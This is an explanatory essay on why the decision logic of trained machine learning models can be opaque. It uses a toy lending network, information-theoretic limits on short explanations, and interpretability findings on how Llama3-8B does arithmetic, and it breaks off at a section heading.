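# Why the decision logic of machine learning models can be opaque

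## What it would mean to recover the rule behind a decision

Machine learning builds computer programs from examples, so a programmer doesn't have to write out what to do in each case. A developer collects past cases with known answers and runs a procedure that adjusts a large set of numbers until the program's outputs come close to those answers. The resulting program, called a trained model, can classify medical scans or score loan applications accurately, and its owner can print out every number in it. But often nobody, including the people who built the model, can state a rule that leads from a given input to the output. Engineers and journalists call such a model a black box. The term covers several different conditions, and in some of them there is no rule to recover.

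### How training produces a decision function

Most of the models in question are neural networks. An invented example shows the parts. A lender wants to score applicants on three inputs: annual income, existing debt (both in thousands of dollars) and years at the current address. These numbers enter a network whose basic unit, the neuron, does one small piece of arithmetic. It multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant called the bias, and passes on the total if it is positive and zero if it is not:

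h = max(0, w₁ × income + w₂ × debt + w₃ × years + b)

Let the weights be 0.04 for income, −0.10 for debt and 0.30 for years at the same address, and let the bias be −1. For an applicant with an income of 50, a debt of 15 and three years at the same address, the total is 2.0 − 1.5 + 0.9 − 1.0, so the neuron outputs 0.4. With only one year at the address, the total drops to −0.2 and the neuron outputs zero.

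The neurons are arranged in layers. In the lender's network, 100 neurons take the three inputs, another 100 take the outputs of the first layer, and a final neuron converts its total into a score between 0 and 1. The lender approves the loan if the score is 0.5 or above. Even this toy network has 10,601 parameters (its weights and biases), and large language models have billions.

Training sets the network's parameters, which start out random and produce worthless scores. The lender has records of, say, 20,000 past loans, each marked as repaid or not. The training algorithm runs a batch of records through the network, measures how far the scores lie from the recorded outcomes (the training error), and calculates for every parameter whether a slight increase would raise or lower that error. It then moves each parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the error and goes on to the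 next batch. After many thousands of rounds the error stops falling, and the lender freezes the parameters. Nobody writes an instruction about debt at any point in this process. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) explains that developers design the training procedure rather than the particular behaviours that emerge from it.

Training produces a mathematical function that maps inputs to outputs, called the model's *decision function*. *On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (Leblanc, 2023) distinguishes this function from the algorithm that tuned it. The distinction is useful because a person can understand the algorithm without understanding the function it produced. Leblanc also reserves the word *feature* for a quantity that means something to people, such as annual income but not a single pixel. A feature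 can combine several inputs. Debt as a share of income is a feature, although the lender never enters it. Finding out whether any neuron in the network computes something like it requires examining the network, and often there is no clear yes or no. OpenAI reports that in ordinary networks each neuron connects to thousands of others and most neurons seem to perform many distinct functions.

### A policy and a network that mostly agree

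Suppose the lender also has a written policy from the years before the network. The policy is to approve anyone whose debt is below 10 per cent of income, or below 40 per cent if they have lived at the same address for at least two years, and to refuse everyone else. Suppose also that the policy and the network give the same answer for 96 of every 100 applicants.

An applicant with an income of 50, a debt of 15 and one year at the current address is among the other four. The debt is 30 per cent of income, so the policy is to refuse the loan, and a loan officer can explain that the applicant is a year short at the current address. The applicant can wait a year, pay the debt down below 5, or show that the address on file is out of date. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2018) describes the same uses for the reasons behind a refused loan, which are to strengthen the next application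 or to contest a flawed premise.

The network gives this applicant a score of 0.54, which means approval. If asked for the reason, the officer can offer only 10,601 numbers and a chain of multiplications that ends in 0.54. The chain is complete and correct, but no part of it corresponds to a clause. The officer also cannot cite the policy as the network's reason, even though the two agree in 96 per cent of cases. The policy does not match the network's decision in this case, and where the two do agree, the network may have reached the same answer in a different way.

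### Rules, explanations and three demands

A *rule* is a statement that whenever an input meets a given condition, the output has a given property. "Whenever debt exceeds 60 per cent of income, the output is a refusal" is a rule about the lender's network if it holds without exception, even though nobody wrote it down beforehand.

A *local explanation* accounts for one output, or for the outputs near one input, while a *global explanation* is meant to hold for all inputs of interest. *What is Interpretability?* (Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher, 2020) illustrates the difference with a network that has learned to output the absolute value of a number. For positive inputs, "the output equals the input" is a correct local explanation and simpler than the full function, but it is false for −1. Some writers use "global" more loosely. Leblanc applies it to descriptions of a model's average behaviour,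 which can hide exceptions. For example, a longer stay at one address might raise the lender's scores on average but lower them for applicants with heavy debts.

A *recoverable rule structure* is a set of rules that a person can find and follow, that matches the model's outputs, and that reflects how the model produces them. A set of rules can meet any two of these conditions without meeting the third.

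A printout of all the parameters, with the arithmetic for one applicant, is the computation itself and matches the output perfectly, but no person can follow it. Erasmus and colleagues discuss a real network that sorts mammograms by the density of the breast tissue. Its developers trained it on 41,479 images, and in testing it agreed with expert assessments 77 per cent of the time. The network's classification of an image follows by deduction from the numbers that encode the image, the network's weights, and the convention that the most probable category wins. By a standard account in the philosophy of science, that deduction is already an explanation. Erasmus and colleagues conclude that complexity never makes an output less explainable, only harder to understand. Sheh and Monteath (2018), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, accept that a dump of weights comes from the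 true decision process, but add that for all but the most trivial problems it is neither understandable nor efficient enough to be useful. If so, establishing that a network's outputs have an explanation settles very little, and the harder question is whether they have one that a person can use.

Readable rules can also match every output without playing any part in producing them. Quine (1970), in *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, imagined two English grammars that pick out exactly the same sentences. The boys at one Danish school learn English from one grammar, the boys at another school learn it from the other, and they all end up sounding alike. For Quine, a grammar fits speech if it describes it truly, and guides speech if it helps cause it. Both grammars fit the speech of all the boys, but each guides only the boys who learned from it.

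Quine held that a rule guides a speaker only if the speaker knows the rule and can state it. He was wary of the idea, which he found in the linguist Noam Chomsky, that people follow one of two equivalent grammars without being able to state either. Equivalent grammars allow the same sentences, so the sentences alone cannot show which one people follow, and Quine wanted to know what other evidence could. Such evidence is easier to get for a neural network, because an investigator can read every intermediate value, disable chosen neurons and see which outputs change. A rule reflects how a network works if parts of the computation play the roles described in the rule, and experiments can test whether they do.

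Rules that match a model's outputs on one set of cases can disagree on the next. Lipton describes a set of pictures in which the only orange objects are basketballs. A classifier trained on them might label everything orange as a basketball, and it would score well on further pictures of the same kind. A rule based on the presence of a basketball and a rule based on the colour orange would both match its outputs on those pictures, but only the colour rule would correctly predict that the classifier labels a pumpkin as a basketball.

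In *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a report from the US standards agency NIST, Phillips, Hahn and colleagues set two separate requirements for explanations. An explanation is *meaningful* if its intended audience understands it, and it has *explanation accuracy* if it correctly reflects how the system reached its output. They consider imitating the system's predictions insufficient for explanation accuracy. They also distinguish explanation accuracy from decision accuracy, which is whether the system's decision is correct. The lender's network may be correct to refuse an applicant who would have defaulted, even if the refusal letter gives a false reason.

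Some statements about a model are readable and true to its mechanism but don't determine its output. "Heavy debt lowers the score" may describe what some neurons in the lender's model do, but nobody could use it to work out whether a debt of 15 is too heavy. It therefore falls short as a recovered rule, though Phillips and colleagues accept simplifications of this kind for audiences that need only the main point.

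All three demands can be met to different degrees. A set of rules may match 96 per cent of a model's outputs or 99.9 per cent, and an engineer with a free week can follow more rules than an applicant at a counter. Watson and Floridi, whose framework Erasmus and colleagues discuss, score explanations on accuracy, simplicity and relevance, which correspond roughly to the three demands, and look for the best balance among them. Such a balance is reasonable for explanations in daily use, but it achieves less than recovering the rule, because a high score for simplicity can make up for giving a rule that the network does not use.

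### Transparency and explanation after the fact

Much of the vocabulary of this field comes from Lipton, who found that researchers called their models interpretable without agreeing on what the word meant. Lipton sorted the meanings into two groups. *Transparency* concerns how a model works. *Post hoc* (after-the-fact) explanation extracts further information from a model, often without showing how it works. Examples include captions generated by a second model, heat maps of the pixels that most affect an output, and past cases that resemble the present one.

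Lipton distinguishes three levels of transparency. A model has *simulatability* if a person can take the inputs and parameters and step through every calculation in a reasonable time. It has *decomposability* if each input, parameter and calculation makes sense by itself, as when one branch of a decision tree stands for "diastolic blood pressure over 150". *Algorithmic transparency* concerns what can be proved about the training procedure, such as that it always arrives at the same solution, and deep networks lack such guarantees.

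A model's type only partly determines whether people can recover the rule behind its decisions. Each rule in a list of several thousand if-then rules is readable, but no one can hold the whole list in mind. Lipton points out that unwieldy rule lists and deep decision trees can be less transparent than a compact neural network. Readable parts can also mislead. In a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, the weight linking vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. Lipton also observes that humans have none of these forms of transparency, which bears on the dispute over whether a decision needs a recoverable rule at all.

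Recovering the rule has features of both families. The lender's network is not simulatable at the level of its parameters, and it will not become so. But there might be a shorter, higher-level description in terms of debt ratios and thresholds, and experiments might show that the parameters implement it. Such a description would come after the fact, like a post hoc explanation, but would still describe how the model works. Erasmus and colleagues use "interpretation" for the step from an unwieldy explanation to one that people can grasp. Most post hoc explanations involve that step without any check that the new account matches the model's computation, and Lipton warns that methods tuned to please their users may yield plausible falsehoods.

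### Four conditions that share a name

Jenna Burrell's *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016) separated three sources of opacity that public debate had treated as one: deliberate concealment by companies and institutions, the public's lack of technical training, and a mismatch between mathematical optimisation over very many dimensions and the scale of human reasoning. Burrell illustrated the mismatch with a network that reads handwritten digits without breaking the task into steps a person might name, such as finding a horizontal bar or a closed oval. This third source needs to be divided further, because it includes both rules that nobody has found and cases where no short rule exists.

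Secrecy is the simplest condition, and disclosure removes it. If the lender kept its two-clause policy private, refused applicants could not see the rule, but any clerk with access to it could understand it. Simple models can be secret too. Lipton reports that the American credit-scoring company FICO trains its credit models by logistic regression, a method that adds up weighted inputs, and gives interpretability as a reason. A company can easily read the weights of such a model while withholding them from the public.

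Disclosing a model's rules does not help a reader who lacks the training to understand them. If the lender had published its policy as forty lines of program code, most applicants would be no better off, though a programmer could translate it in an afternoon. A model is *opaque* in the strict sense only when nobody can trace its outputs to a rule structure that a person could follow, even with full access to the parameters. Neither secrecy nor a reader's lack of training makes a model opaque in this sense.

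The strict sense applies where a rule exists and nobody has found it. The lender's network might compare debt with income against a threshold that loosens with each year at the address, with the work spread over thousands of parameters that no one has untangled. Researchers do sometimes find such rules. OpenAI's researchers trained language models on program code while forcing the vast majority of the weights to zero, then looked for the components that determine whether a piece of quoted text should end in a single or a double quotation mark. They isolated a handful that detect the opening mark, register its type and copy that type to the end. Those components still did the task with the rest of the model removed, and the model failed once the researchers deleted the few connections among them. The network was using the rule before anyone could state it. However, the researchers had built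 these networks to be easy to read, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary ones.

The remaining condition is that no short rule exists. The lender's score might be the sum of several hundred small adjustments, each for its own range of incomes, debts and addresses, a mechanism that researchers call a bag of heuristics. Even if each adjustment were easy to understand, a complete and correct statement of the decision function might be nearly as long as the parameter list. The mathematics of description length makes this idea precise. In that case, more research could produce approximations, or rules for some applicants, but not a short, exact rule for all of them. The officer could not distinguish this case from one in which a short rule exists but nobody has found it, since a failed search may only mean that the searchers used the wrong tools.

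### In what sense the rules are arbitrary

Once the lender has frozen the parameters, a network gives the same applicant the same score every time, even if its inner rules are *arbitrary*. A rule is arbitrary, in the sense that matters for opacity, if training kept it because it lowered the training error and no principle links it to the other rules. Both clauses of the lender's old policy test whether the applicant can carry the debt, and a person who knows that can guess how the policy's author would have treated a case the clauses do not cover. Suppose the network, by contrast, adds 0.03 to the score of applicants with four to seven years at an address and a debt under 12, because people like that repaid slightly more often in the lender's records. The records support the adjustment, but knowing it does not help anyone predict how the network scores applicants who have stayed eight years.

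Lipton recounts a similar medical case from work by Caruana and colleagues. A model trained to predict death from pneumonia assigned a lower risk to patients who also had asthma, probably because hospitals had treated those patients more aggressively and fewer of them died. The association was real and lowered the training error, but no medical principle supports the rule that asthma protects against pneumonia, and a doctor would not have guessed it from the model's other, sensible rules. The investigators could read this rule once they looked. In a network with thousands of such adjustments, understanding some of them gives a person little basis for predicting the rest.

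## When a model has no short description

Proving or refuting the claim that a decision function has no short, exact rule requires a measure of how short the function's description can be. Mathematicians have had such a measure since the 1960s.

### The length of the shortest program

The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a function is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that computes the function correctly on every input. The lender's two-clause policy fits into a line of code with fewer than 50 characters, so its complexity is at most about 400 bits at eight bits per character. A program for the lender's network could consist of its 10,601 parameters and a few lines that do the arithmetic, which comes to about 340,000 bits at 32 bits per parameter. This is only an upper limit on the network's complexity. If the network in fact compared debt with income in some simple way, its complexity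 might be only a few hundred bits, because a program of that length could give the same outputs.

The length of the shortest program that computes a function depends on the programming language, but only up to a fixed amount. A program written in one language will run in another if an interpreter precedes it, and the interpreter's length does not depend on the function. This difference hardly matters for very complex functions, but it can matter a great deal for explanations that a person might read, because the interpreter may be longer than the explanation.

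No procedure can compute the exact Kolmogorov complexity of every function, though finding a shorter program for a function lowers the upper limit on its complexity. For any fixed set of mathematical axioms, there is also a length L such that nobody can prove from those axioms that a particular function needs a program longer than L. A researcher can therefore show that a network has a short description by producing one, but often cannot prove that it has none.

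### Explanations as shorter programs

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, applies this measure to explanations. Rao treats a model as a function f and an explanation as a function g that approximates it. An explanation counts as interpretable if its complexity is at most k bits, a limit that represents how much the audience can take in. The *worst-case error* of an explanation is the largest disagreement between f and g on any input, and the *expected error* is the average disagreement, weighted by how likely each input is.

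Two quantities then describe how explainable a model is:

ε_f(k) = the smallest error that an explanation of at most k bits can achieve

κ_f(δ) = the smallest number of bits with which an explanation can achieve an error of at most δ

Rao calls ε_f the explanation error function and κ_f the explanation complexity function. Each determines the other, since k bits are enough for an error of δ exactly when k is at least κ_f(δ). The lender's policy takes at most 400 bits and disagrees with the network on 4 applicants in 100. If we measure error as expected error over the applicants, ε_f(400) is therefore at most 0.04, and κ_f(0.04) is at most 400.

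According to Rao's complexity gap theorem, an explanation g with lower complexity than a model f must differ from it on at least one input. Complexity here is the length of the shortest program that computes a function. If g and f gave the same output on every input, they would be the same function, so the shortest program for g would also compute f. But that program is shorter than the shortest program for f, which is a contradiction.

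Because the proof uses only the definition of complexity, it guarantees only one disagreement between the explanation and the model, perhaps over an applicant who will never exist. It also compares the explanation with the model's shortest program, not with its parameter list, so a 400-bit rule could match a 340,000-bit network on every input if the network had a 400-bit description. The theorem therefore applies only to models that compute highly complex functions, and showing that such functions are common requires a separate argument.

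### Counting the functions of twenty questions

Suppose the lender replaces its three numbers with 20 yes/no questions. There are 2^20 = 1,048,576 possible sets of answers. A decision function assigns "approve" or "refuse" to each set, so there are 2^1,048,576 decision functions.

There are far fewer short programs than functions of 20 questions. There is one program of zero bits, there are two of one bit, four of two bits, and so on, which makes 2^1001 − 1 programs of at most 1,000 bits. Each program computes at most one function, so fewer than one function in 2^1,047,575 has a description of at most 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters of text. Even descriptions of up to a million bits, which would fill some 60 pages, cover fewer than one function in 2^48,575. Almost no function, then, has a description noticeably shorter than its table.

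A lender might accept an explanation that is wrong now and then. If an explanation may be wrong on 10 per cent of the rows, a single description will serve for every function that differs from it on no more than 104,857 rows. With n rows and an allowed share of errors δ, the number of such functions is at most 2^(n × H(δ)), where H is the binary entropy:

H(δ) = δ log₂(1/δ) + (1 − δ) log₂(1/(1 − δ))

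Since H(0.1) is 0.469, each description can be right on at least nine-tenths of the rows for at most about 2^492,000 functions. Covering all 2^1,048,576 functions would therefore take about 2^557,000 descriptions, which must be up to about 557,000 bits long. If the length limit is noticeably lower, the descriptions cover almost none of the functions. Allowing errors on a tenth of the rows thus shortens the table by nearly half, but the result would still fill about 35 pages.

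In a similar theorem for random yes/no functions, Rao claims that every explanation even slightly shorter than the full table has an error of at least 25 per cent. The claim does not hold for that whole range. A program could list the correct answers for three quarters of the rows and output "refuse" for the rest. It would be about a quarter shorter than the table and wrong on only about 12.5 per cent of the rows. Rao's proof does hold for explanations up to about 18 per cent of the table's length, which is roughly 189,000 bits for 20 questions.

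The figure of 557,000 bits applies to functions with no pattern. Vereshchagin and Vitányi, in *Rate Distortion and Denoising of Individual Data Using Kolmogorov complexity*, studied how the shortest description of an individual string of bits shrinks as the permitted share of errors, δ, grows. The column of answers in the lender's table is such a string. For a patternless string of n bits, their results give a description length of about n × (1 − H(δ)), which agrees with the count above. For strings with some structure, they proved that the curve of description length against permitted errors can take almost any shape. In one of their examples, raising the permitted errors from a sixth of the bits to a third barely shortens the description.

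Other strings have much shorter descriptions if a few errors are allowed. Vereshchagin and Vitányi describe an experiment with a picture of a simple cross covered in random noise. An exact description of the noisy picture took about 3,100 bits, but about 250 bits were enough to recover the clean cross with three wrong pixels. A trained model could similarly consist of a short rule that covers most inputs and a long list of scattered exceptions. Its complexity would be high, but a short explanation would still be right most of the time.

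### Smooth functions and small neighbourhoods

Many models produce scores that change gradually with their inputs. A function is *Lipschitz continuous* with constant L if moving the input by a distance s changes the output by at most L × s. Rao derives an upper limit on κ_f for such functions when there are d inputs, each on a scale from 0 to 1. He divides the input space into equal boxes, m along each side, and records the function's value at the centre of each box. No point lies farther than √d/(2m) from the centre of its box, so the error is at most L√d/(2m). When m is just large enough to reduce this error to δ, the description contains m^d values, and for a fixed d its length is of order (L/δ)^d × log(L/δ).

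With L = 2 and a permitted error of 0.05, a model with three inputs needs 35 boxes along each side and therefore 42,875 values. A model with 20 inputs needs 90 boxes along each side and about 10^39 values.

Descriptions of these lengths are sufficient, but shorter ones may exist. For example, a smooth function of 20 inputs may have a formula that fits on one line. The lower bound that Rao takes to confirm that exponential growth is unavoidable fails as stated, because a constant function satisfies the smoothness condition for every L and a few bits describe it without error. Even if the bound held, it would only require the description to grow in proportion to d × log(L/δ), which is not exponential in d.

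A better argument uses counting to show that some smooth functions have enormous descriptions. Suppose the space of 20 inputs is cut into 19 boxes along each side, and each box contains a small bump that points either up or down. If the bumps are the right size, all of these functions satisfy the condition for L = 2, and no single explanation is within 0.05 of two of them everywhere. The direction of the bump can be chosen independently in each of the 19^20 boxes, so most of the functions need descriptions of about 4 × 10^25 bits. But these functions again have no pattern, and no network that anyone could build has enough parameters to compute a typical one.

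Explaining a model locally, near one input, is easier than explaining it globally. Rao proves that the smallest achievable worst-case error is, on average, no greater near an input than over all inputs, because a global explanation can also serve as a local one. A stronger theorem gives the length of a local explanation as about log(Lr/δ) bits within a distance r of the input, however many inputs the model has. The proof is complete only if r is at most δ/L. Within that distance the output changes by at most δ, so a single number describes it well enough. With L = 2 and δ = 0.05, r is at most a fortieth of an input's scale, and the whole explanation for the applicant with a score of 0.54 would be "the score is about 0.54", which is accurate but gives the applicant no reason for the score.

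For larger neighbourhoods, Rao suggests a program that finds which small region an input falls into and returns the value for that region. The estimate of the program's length leaves out the bits needed to store those values. There may be on the order of (Lr/δ)^d regions, so the length can again grow exponentially with the number of inputs.

### A theorem about regulation

Rao's regulatory impossibility theorem states that no set of rules can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can interpret, and negligible explanation error. Rao assumes that people can take in only a limited number of bits. A model with unrestricted capabilities can exceed that limit by any margin, and by the gap theorem, any explanation that people can interpret will then contain errors.

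This argument assumes that greater capability brings greater complexity, that an interpretable explanation must be short, and that a negligible error means no error on any input. The third assumption is the least plausible for a regulator. For yes/no decisions, the theorem guarantees only that the explanation will be wrong on at least one possible input, and a regulator might accept an explanation that fails for one applicant in a million. For continuous scores, the theorem guarantees even less, because the difference between the explanation's score and the model's can be arbitrarily small. Rao writes that the guaranteed error exceeds any negligible level once a model is complex enough, but the bound in the proof does not grow with complexity.

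A weaker claim still holds, which is that if a regulation requires explanations of at most k bits with an error of at most δ, nobody can comply for a model whose κ_f(δ) is greater than k. Rao recommends that regulators state both numbers and set stricter error limits for riskier uses. This is sensible, although no authority could calculate κ_f for an actual model. Rao also sees a possible contradiction in the European Union's AI Act, which requires both accuracy and "sufficient transparency" in high-risk systems. However, an explanation with occasional errors could still be "sufficient".

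Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, start from the complexity of the task instead of the model. They prove that four conditions cannot all hold: the task is complex, the model performs well, the explanation is short, and the explanation is completely faithful to the model's behaviour. Suppose that somebody has a complete explanation of the probabilities Q(y|x) that a model assigns to the possible answers y to a question x. To write down the right answer, it is enough to write the explanation and then a code that picks out y. The code needs about −log₂ Q(y|x) bits, so it is short if the model considers the right answer likely. The two parts together cannot be shorter than C(y|x), the length of the shortest program that produces the answer from the question. Up to small terms, this gives

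−log₂ Q(y|x) + length of the explanation ≥ C(y|x)

If the right answers are long and irregular and the model predicts them well, an explanation of the model has to be long. The inequality does not assume that the model is a typical function, so it is more relevant to chatbots and image generators than a count of all functions is. But it hardly constrains explanations of the lender's model, because a loan decision is a single bit, so C(y|x) is a few bits at most and almost any explanation is long enough. The proof also covers only explanations that reproduce the model's probabilities to any desired precision. Suzuki and Wang leave partly faithful explanations to future work and advise regulators to assume that explanations will always be incomplete.

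### Trained models are not typical functions

Nearly all functions of 20 questions lack a short description, but training does not pick functions at random. A network like the lender's, with 20 inputs instead of three, has 12,301 parameters. These parameters describe what the network computes, and at 32 bits each they total about 394,000 bits. Matching a typical function on even 90 per cent of the rows takes about 557,000 bits, so no setting of the parameters could make this network match a typical function that closely.

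If the network accurately predicts repayment for applicants who were not in its training records, both the world and the network must have some regularity. In a patternless table, the rows that a learner has seen contain no information about the others.

Networks are also biased towards simple functions before any training, as Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) showed in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*. They studied functions of seven yes/no inputs, each of which can be written as a table with 128 rows. They set the parameters of small networks at random 100 million times and recorded the resulting functions. Simple functions were vastly more probable than complex ones, with complexity estimated by a standard file-compression method. They then trained networks on 64 of the rows and tested them on the other 64. A learner that picked at random among the 2^64 functions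 consistent with the training rows did no better than chance. The networks did far better when the target function was simple, but poorly when it was very complex.

This is good evidence that trained networks are not patternless, but it does not show that they have descriptions a person could read. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) reported that engineers could not readily compress networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, below about 100,000 parameters. They attributed this to the world itself, which contains many facts that no principle generates. For example, people know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that clowns often hold them, and that one in a famous song is red. A model that has to encode many such facts may be far simpler than a typical function and still be far too complex for anyone to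 follow.

### Inputs that never occur

The gap theorem covers every possible input, whereas a lender cares about actual applicants. Many combinations of answers are contradictory or absurd, and perhaps only 5,000 of the million rows ever occur. A list of those rows with the network's decisions takes 21 bits per row, or 105,000 bits in total, however irregularly the network behaves on the other rows.

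Rao states that an explanation with zero error must be as complex as the model, and extends this to expected error. The extension holds only if every input has some chance of occurring. Otherwise a model could behave simply on all real applicants and chaotically on impossible ones, and a short rule would have an expected error of zero. The inputs that occur also matter in another of Rao's theorems. If they lie close to a surface of lower dimension, the length of the description depends on the dimension of that surface. If data with 1,000 input variables lie near a 10-dimensional surface, the exponent in the bound for smooth functions falls from 1,000 to 10.

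Shorter explanations of this kind are not guaranteed to hold for an applicant unlike earlier ones, and such an applicant may need an explanation most.

### Short descriptions that nobody can read

Even a short description may be useless as an explanation. Suppose an engineer writes a 3,000-character program that invents 20,000 applicants from a formula with random noise, then trains the 12,301-parameter network on them. All the random choices depend on a starting number, the seed, which the engineer sets to 7. Anyone who runs the program with the same software and seed gets exactly the same network. In a programming language that includes the training software, the network's complexity is therefore at most about 24,000 bits, a small fraction of the 394,000 bits in its parameters. With real loan records, the description would not be this short, because it would have to include the records,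 and 20,000 of them at 21 bits each would take up more space than the parameters.

An applicant who asked about a refusal could receive the training program and the number 7, which together would be a complete, exact and short description of the network. The applicant could train the network again and confirm the refusal, but would not learn which answers had counted against the application. The program shows how the parameters were produced but not how they turn 20 answers into a decision.

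Lillicrap and Kording observe that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. Students understand that code, but nobody can say how the trained network tells a cat from a dog. Compressing the trained networks did not make them any more readable.

The example of the seed shows why Rao is wrong to describe Kolmogorov complexity as the minimum mental effort needed to understand a function. The measure does not account for how long a program takes to run, whether its steps mean anything to a person, or what form a reader needs. A boundary such as "debt above a third of income" is one line of algebra, but it becomes a long series of steps if each rule can only compare a single input with a fixed number. Suzuki and Wang more carefully treat shortness as necessary but not sufficient for an interpretable explanation. On that reading, the impossibility results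 still hold, because a model without a short description has no legible one either. But a short description does not guarantee a legible one, and even tiny networks can be hard to explain.

How legible a model is also depends on who is reading it. In *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming*, Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani (2026) gave OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra the weights of small networks and asked it to analyse, repair or build them. It solved all 448 problems whose answer followed from the weights alone, and 241 of its 243 failures involved trained weights.

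### Succinct algorithms

A better criterion would ask for a short account of the steps by which the model computes its output. Seiller (2026) proposes such a criterion in *Mathematical Informatics*. Seiller defines an algorithm as a finite diagram of states joined by arrows, each labelled with an operation on data. A program implements the algorithm if it can be assembled by replacing each arrow with code that carries out the operation. The algorithm is *succinct* if its size grows more slowly than the program's. Seiller suggests that a neural network is explainable in a strong sense if it has a succinct algorithm.

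By this criterion, the training program and its seed do not count as an explanation, because the network does not carry out its training steps when it scores an applicant. A list of the network's matrices does not count either. Seiller accepts that such a list is formally an algorithm but considers it uninformative because it is no more abstract than the network.

The definition of a succinct algorithm must also fix the permitted operations in advance. Otherwise, a diagram with a single arrow named "compute the score" would be a succinct algorithm for every scoring program. With fixed operations, a counting argument like the one for 20 questions shows that the share of programs with a succinct algorithm tends to zero as programs get longer. This result is again about typical programs, so it may not apply to trained networks, which are not typical.

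Even a succinct algorithm can be too long for a person to follow. If "succinct" meant no larger than the square root of the program's size, a program of 100 billion symbols could have a succinct algorithm with more than 300,000 parts. Seiller leaves open whether trained networks contain succinct algorithms of any size.

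## Models that compute with many small rules

Researchers have to examine the parts of a trained network to learn how it reaches its outputs, because counting arguments cannot show this. Arithmetic is a good test case, because people already know a short, exact procedure for it. Experiments on several language models suggest that they do arithmetic with a bag of heuristics, made up of hundreds or thousands of narrow rules, rather than by following a procedure like the one children learn at school or by memorising the answers. A small network that learned the board game Othello seems to work in a similar way. These results show what training can produce, but the models date from 2021 to 2024 and are much weaker than the leading models of late 2026, which may work differently.

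### Tracing "226 − 68 =" through Llama3-8B

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2025) studied four language models that had no special training in arithmetic. It focused mainly on Meta's Llama3-8B, which has about eight billion parameters. On problems with numbers up to 300, this model gets 97 per cent of additions, 96 per cent of subtractions, 92 per cent of divisions and 84 per cent of multiplications right. The paper's running example is "226 − 68 =".

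Llama3-8B is a transformer, the type of network behind most current language models. It splits text into units called tokens, and every whole number below 1,000 is a single token, so the problem has four tokens: 226, −, 68 and =. The network keeps a long list of numbers for each token, and its 32 layers add to these numbers in turn. Each layer contains *attention heads*, which copy information from one token's list to another's, and a block of neurons called an *MLP* (multilayer perceptron), which works on each token's list separately. After the last layer, the network converts the list at the "=" sign into a score, or *logit*, for every possible next token, and the token with the highest logit is the model's answer.

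To find the components that matter, the team used *activation patching*. They ran the model on a different problem, such as "21 + 17 =", and stored the output of every component. Then they ran "226 − 68 =" and replaced the output of one component with its stored value. If that component takes part in the calculation, the probability of 158 should fall and the probability of 38 should rise. With P for the probabilities before the replacement and P* for those after it, the effect is

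E = ½ × [(P*(38) − P(38)) / P(38) + (P(158) − P*(158)) / P*(158)]

For example, if a replacement raised the probability of 38 from 0.001 to 0.002 and cut that of 158 from 0.9 to 0.6, the effect would be ½ × (1 + 0.5) = 0.75.

The components with large effects form a circuit with a simple layout. The first MLP adds information about each number to that number's list. One of its neurons responds to numbers near 17 or 170, another to numbers above 100, and another to numbers that end in 8. A few attention heads then copy this information to the "=" sign. Six heads are enough for addition, subtraction and division, while multiplication needs 20. The MLPs in the second half of the network do the remaining computation. A simple classifier that the team trained to read the answer from the network's lists succeeded only at the "=" sign from layer 16 on.

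The team then tested whether this circuit was sufficient by replacing the output of every other component with its average over many arithmetic problems. They divided the logit of the right answer by the highest logit and rescaled the result so that the intact model scores 1 and a fully disabled one scores 0. The circuit scored 0.96 on average on this measure of faithfulness. This means that the logit of the right answer stays close to the highest logit, though in some cases a wrong number could be slightly ahead, so the score does not imply that the circuit alone solves 96 per cent of the problems.

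### How range and last-digit rules add up to 158

Most neurons in the late MLPs hardly matter for arithmetic. Nikankin and colleagues found that about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5 per cent, were enough for high faithfulness on each of the four operations. That makes about 3,200 neurons per operation over 16 layers, and the sets for any two operations overlap by only about half.

An active neuron raises the logits of some tokens and lowers those of others, always in the same proportions. The team plotted how strongly each important neuron responds to every pair of numbers, and many plots showed patterns a person can name. For subtraction, one neuron in layer 24 is active when the result is between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of the numbers in that range. Another is active when the result ends in 8. A third responds when the second number is between 5 and 25 above a multiple of 50,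 such as 68. Neurons that depend on a single operand, like this one, often supply information to later neurons without promoting an answer themselves.

The range rule and the last-digit rule together still leave 158, 168 and 178 as candidates. Some neurons in the study respond to a number's remainder when it is divided by 3, 7 or another small number. The following table shows how a remainder rule could single out one of these candidates if each rule added one point to the logits of the numbers that fit it.

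| Candidate | Between 150 and 180 | Ends in 8 | Remainder 2 on division by 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 148 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 158 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 161 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 168 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 178 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The real network has far more contributions, and they are unequal, but still no single neuron has to pick out 158. The network outputs 158 as long as that number has the highest total. This is why Nikankin and colleagues describe the circuit as a "bag of heuristics".

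To check how much of the circuit fits this description, the researchers defined several types of heuristic. A neuron might respond to a range of values, a remainder, a pattern of digits (such as a 1 in the hundreds place and a 2 in the units place) or two equal operands. For division, it might also promote a small set of unrelated results. A program then compared each neuron with each heuristic. For a heuristic that covered k problems, it took the k problems to which the neuron contributed most and counted how many the heuristic covered. An overlap of at least 60 per cent counted as a match, and 91 per cent of the 3,200 top neurons matched at least one heuristic.

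The figure of 91 per cent is weaker evidence than it seems, because a neuron can count as matching a rule even when up to 40 per cent of its strongest responses fall outside that rule. The program also tried ranges of several lengths and remainders for eleven divisors, so each neuron had many chances to match something. The team had no independent record of what the neurons do, and chose the threshold after estimating the rate of false matches by hand.

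### What happens without some of the rules

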